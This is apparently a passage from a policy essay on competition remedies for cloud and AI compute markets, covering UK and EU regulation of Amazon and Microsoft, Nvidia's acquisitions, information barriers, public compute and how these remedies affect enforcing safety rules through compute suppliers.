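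Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of UK cloud spending. Customers who wanted to leave faced charges for moving their data out (egress fees) and often had to rework their software. Microsoft also charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged its own cloud customers, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The CMA's cloud inquiry recommended that the regulator consider giving both companies strategic market status, which would let it impose binding rules on their cloud businesses.

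On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary changes instead. Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to charge less for moving data between clouds that a customer uses together. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other and to Google's. The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* reports that Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called this approach pragmatic, while Simon Hansford of the smaller cloud company Civo warned that voluntary promises are hard to enforce.

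By October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and begun linking their data centres, but the CMA wanted more (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. In November it asked cloud developers for evidence about two technical obstacles: managing logins across clouds and using Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines (CMA, 2026, *Business software and cloud services*). Separately, it has proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software and should decide by February 2027.

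These measures will help a bank or a hospital more than a frontier AI developer. Moving 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data would cost about $500,000 at a list price of 5 cents a gigabyte, while Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Software tuned to particular chips ties it to a supplier, as does the minimum it owes whether or not it leaves.

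The EU has gone further with binding rules. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the conduct of the largest digital platforms. Neither cloud met the law's size thresholds, partly because business contracts make individual users hard to count, so the Commission based the designations on a year-long investigation instead. Its preliminary findings in June, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), described AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement".

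Both companies have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they don't. They will have to let customers move data continuously and in real time, and switch freely between software services that run on their clouds. But Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that few of the law's other rules suit cloud computing. A third Commission inquiry into whether the rules need changing is still open. Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court, and that Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google's growing cloud. Microsoft has a point on AI, since Google has the largest minimum commitment from Anthropic.

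The EU's Data Act has applied to cloud companies of all sizes since September 2025. As adopted, it lets a customer leave with no more than two months' notice, normally gives the old provider 30 days to complete the move, and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. But providers may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and services built mainly for one customer are exempt from the ban on switching charges. The law also protects customers in the EU, so it could help Mistral but would hardly affect a contract between two American companies for chips in Indiana.

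Closing the first gap completely would be a mistake. Data-centre lenders rely on long leases, and they would lend far less if customers could leave at two months' notice. Suppliers would then build less or demand more money upfront, which small developers could least afford. Limiting the length of minimum commitments, or letting customers resell unused capacity, would give customers more flexibility without removing the lender's security.

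### Equal terms for every customer

A non-discrimination duty requires a supplier to offer similar customers similar prices, chips and delivery dates. Developers don't lose funding under this remedy, because the supplier can keep its shares and contracts. The duty is hard to enforce because two compute contracts are rarely alike, and a supplier can usually find a technical reason why one customer's chips came later.

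China imposed such a duty on chip sales in 2020, when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken its conditions, but gave no details. By then American export controls had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so the company could hardly have obeyed both governments. The finding also came during a trade dispute, so it is poor evidence of how Nvidia treated its customers.

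American courts rarely order a company to sell to its competitors, so such a duty usually comes from a merger settlement. One could come from Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, which Nvidia agreed to in September 2026 and expects to complete in the first half of 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals. European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the platform open to every make of chip, and Bologa reports that ten civil-society groups have asked for a formal investigation.

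The likely harm is that Hugging Face would come to work best with Nvidia's hardware, leaving models tuned to AMD's or Google's chips harder to find or slower to run. The lightest remedy would be to make Nvidia's promise binding and have an outside engineer check performance on several makes of chip. Blocking the purchase would be simpler to enforce, and developers would lose little because Hugging Face distributes models and does not finance them.

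Nvidia is also discussing a takeover of Reflection AI or a larger investment in it. A ban there would do more harm, because Reflection already relies partly on Nvidia's money. An authority could block a takeover but allow a minority investment, which would let Nvidia keep funding Reflection without controlling it.

The Digital Markets Act requires fair and non-discriminatory access, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission can extend a duty from some listed services to others, so it could use its open inquiry to apply this one to cloud companies. That would be the most useful change for developers, provided it covered scarce AI chips as well as ordinary cloud services.

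### What to keep secret and what to disclose

An information barrier stops a supplier's model builders from seeing what its sales staff learn about a customer. The FTC required a similar barrier in 2017, when Broadcom bought Brocade, which made switches for data storage networks. Broadcom also supplied chips to Cisco, Brocade's only competitor in those switches. The FTC feared that Cisco's confidential designs would reach Brocade, so it made Broadcom keep those designs from Brocade's staff and appointed a monitor.

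A similar order could separate Google's cloud business from the Gemini team. Anthropic would lose no money or compute. The order would work less well at the top of the company, because the executives who divide chips between the cloud business and Gemini need to know roughly how many chips Anthropic has ordered. The Digital Markets Act similarly forbids a gatekeeper to compete with business customers by using non-public data that they generate on its platform. But the rule doesn't clearly cover what a cloud company may learn about a developer's plans through its rights as an investor.

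Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy, but it works only if someone acts on the information. Gatekeepers must already tell the Commission about planned mergers in the digital sector, however small. This rule doesn't cover minority stakes without control, such as Amazon's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI. Authorities could ask companies to report any stake in a developer that comes with a compute contract, and any compute reservation above a set size.

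Regulators should not publish compute prices. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing what customers actually paid for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, probably because the few suppliers stopped offering discounts once they could see one another's. Compute also has few suppliers, so confidential filings would be safer.

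### Public compute and booked-up capacity

If large buyers have reserved most of the supply, equal treatment doesn't help a newcomer much, because there is little left to share. One response is to make buyers release what they don't use. European airports normally reclaim a take-off slot from an airline that uses it less than 80% of the time. Airlines have flown nearly empty planes to keep their slots, and a developer could similarly run pointless jobs to keep its idle chips. Requiring developers to offer spare capacity for resale would give them less reason to run such jobs.

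Governments can also add to the supply of compute. In 2022, two years after OpenAI's GPT-3, a research project led by Hugging Face trained BLOOM, an open language model of about the same size, on a French public supercomputer. Training took 384 GPUs just under four months and gave researchers a large model they could study freely. Newer public machines are much bigger but still small compared with private ones. The UK's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, under 2% of the capacity of the data centre that SpaceX rented to Anthropic.

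The EU plans larger sites called AI gigafactories. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe would have seven, for about €30 billion. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about the size of Anthropic's $35 billion contract with Lambda, one of its smaller suppliers, and about 4% of the $900.9 billion Anthropic has promised in purchases and leases.

The comparison looks better when measured in chips. The Commission's first plan, in 2025, was for about 100,000 advanced chips at each site. Seven sites would have about 700,000, and if each chip did the work of two or three H100s, they would roughly match OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. But the sites will open years later, in seven different places, and the private investors meant to provide most of the money will want paying tenants.

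The gigafactories therefore can't give Europe a developer of OpenAI's present size, but they could make a real difference to a smaller one. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, a single site would have about 0.14 gigawatts, a little more than FutureSearch's estimate for Reflection. Public programmes usually divide their machines among many applicants, but a developer training a large model would need most of a site for several months. Whoever allocates the time would have to favour a few developers, which critics dislike when Amazon does it.

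### Effects on safety enforcement

Some of these remedies would make it harder to enforce safety rules through suppliers. A supplier required to treat all customers equally might break the law by refusing compute for a dangerous training run. Nvidia's position in China shows that this conflict is real, although the American rules there concern national security more than the safety of a particular model. The duty should have an exception for orders from a public body that a court can review, but not for a supplier's own safety judgment, which any supplier could use as a pretext to refuse a competitor.

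A developer that can move its work to another supplier in a week is better protected against a supplier that misuses a safety concern, but it can also escape a supplier whose concern is legitimate. An order that covers every supplier keeps the developer from avoiding legitimate restrictions by switching. Information barriers also need to let compliance staff report a customer's chip use to the authorities without sharing it with their own company's model builders.

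If compute suppliers sold their stakes in AI developers, they would lose one conflict of interest that makes them poor enforcers. But they would still earn billions renting compute to the same developers, so the benefit is too small to justify forcing a sale while a developer still needs the money.

Confidential disclosure helps both competition and safety. An authority with a list of every large reservation could work out which developers have enough compute for a training run above a safety threshold, even if they split that compute among several clouds. It would also see how much capacity is left for everyone else.
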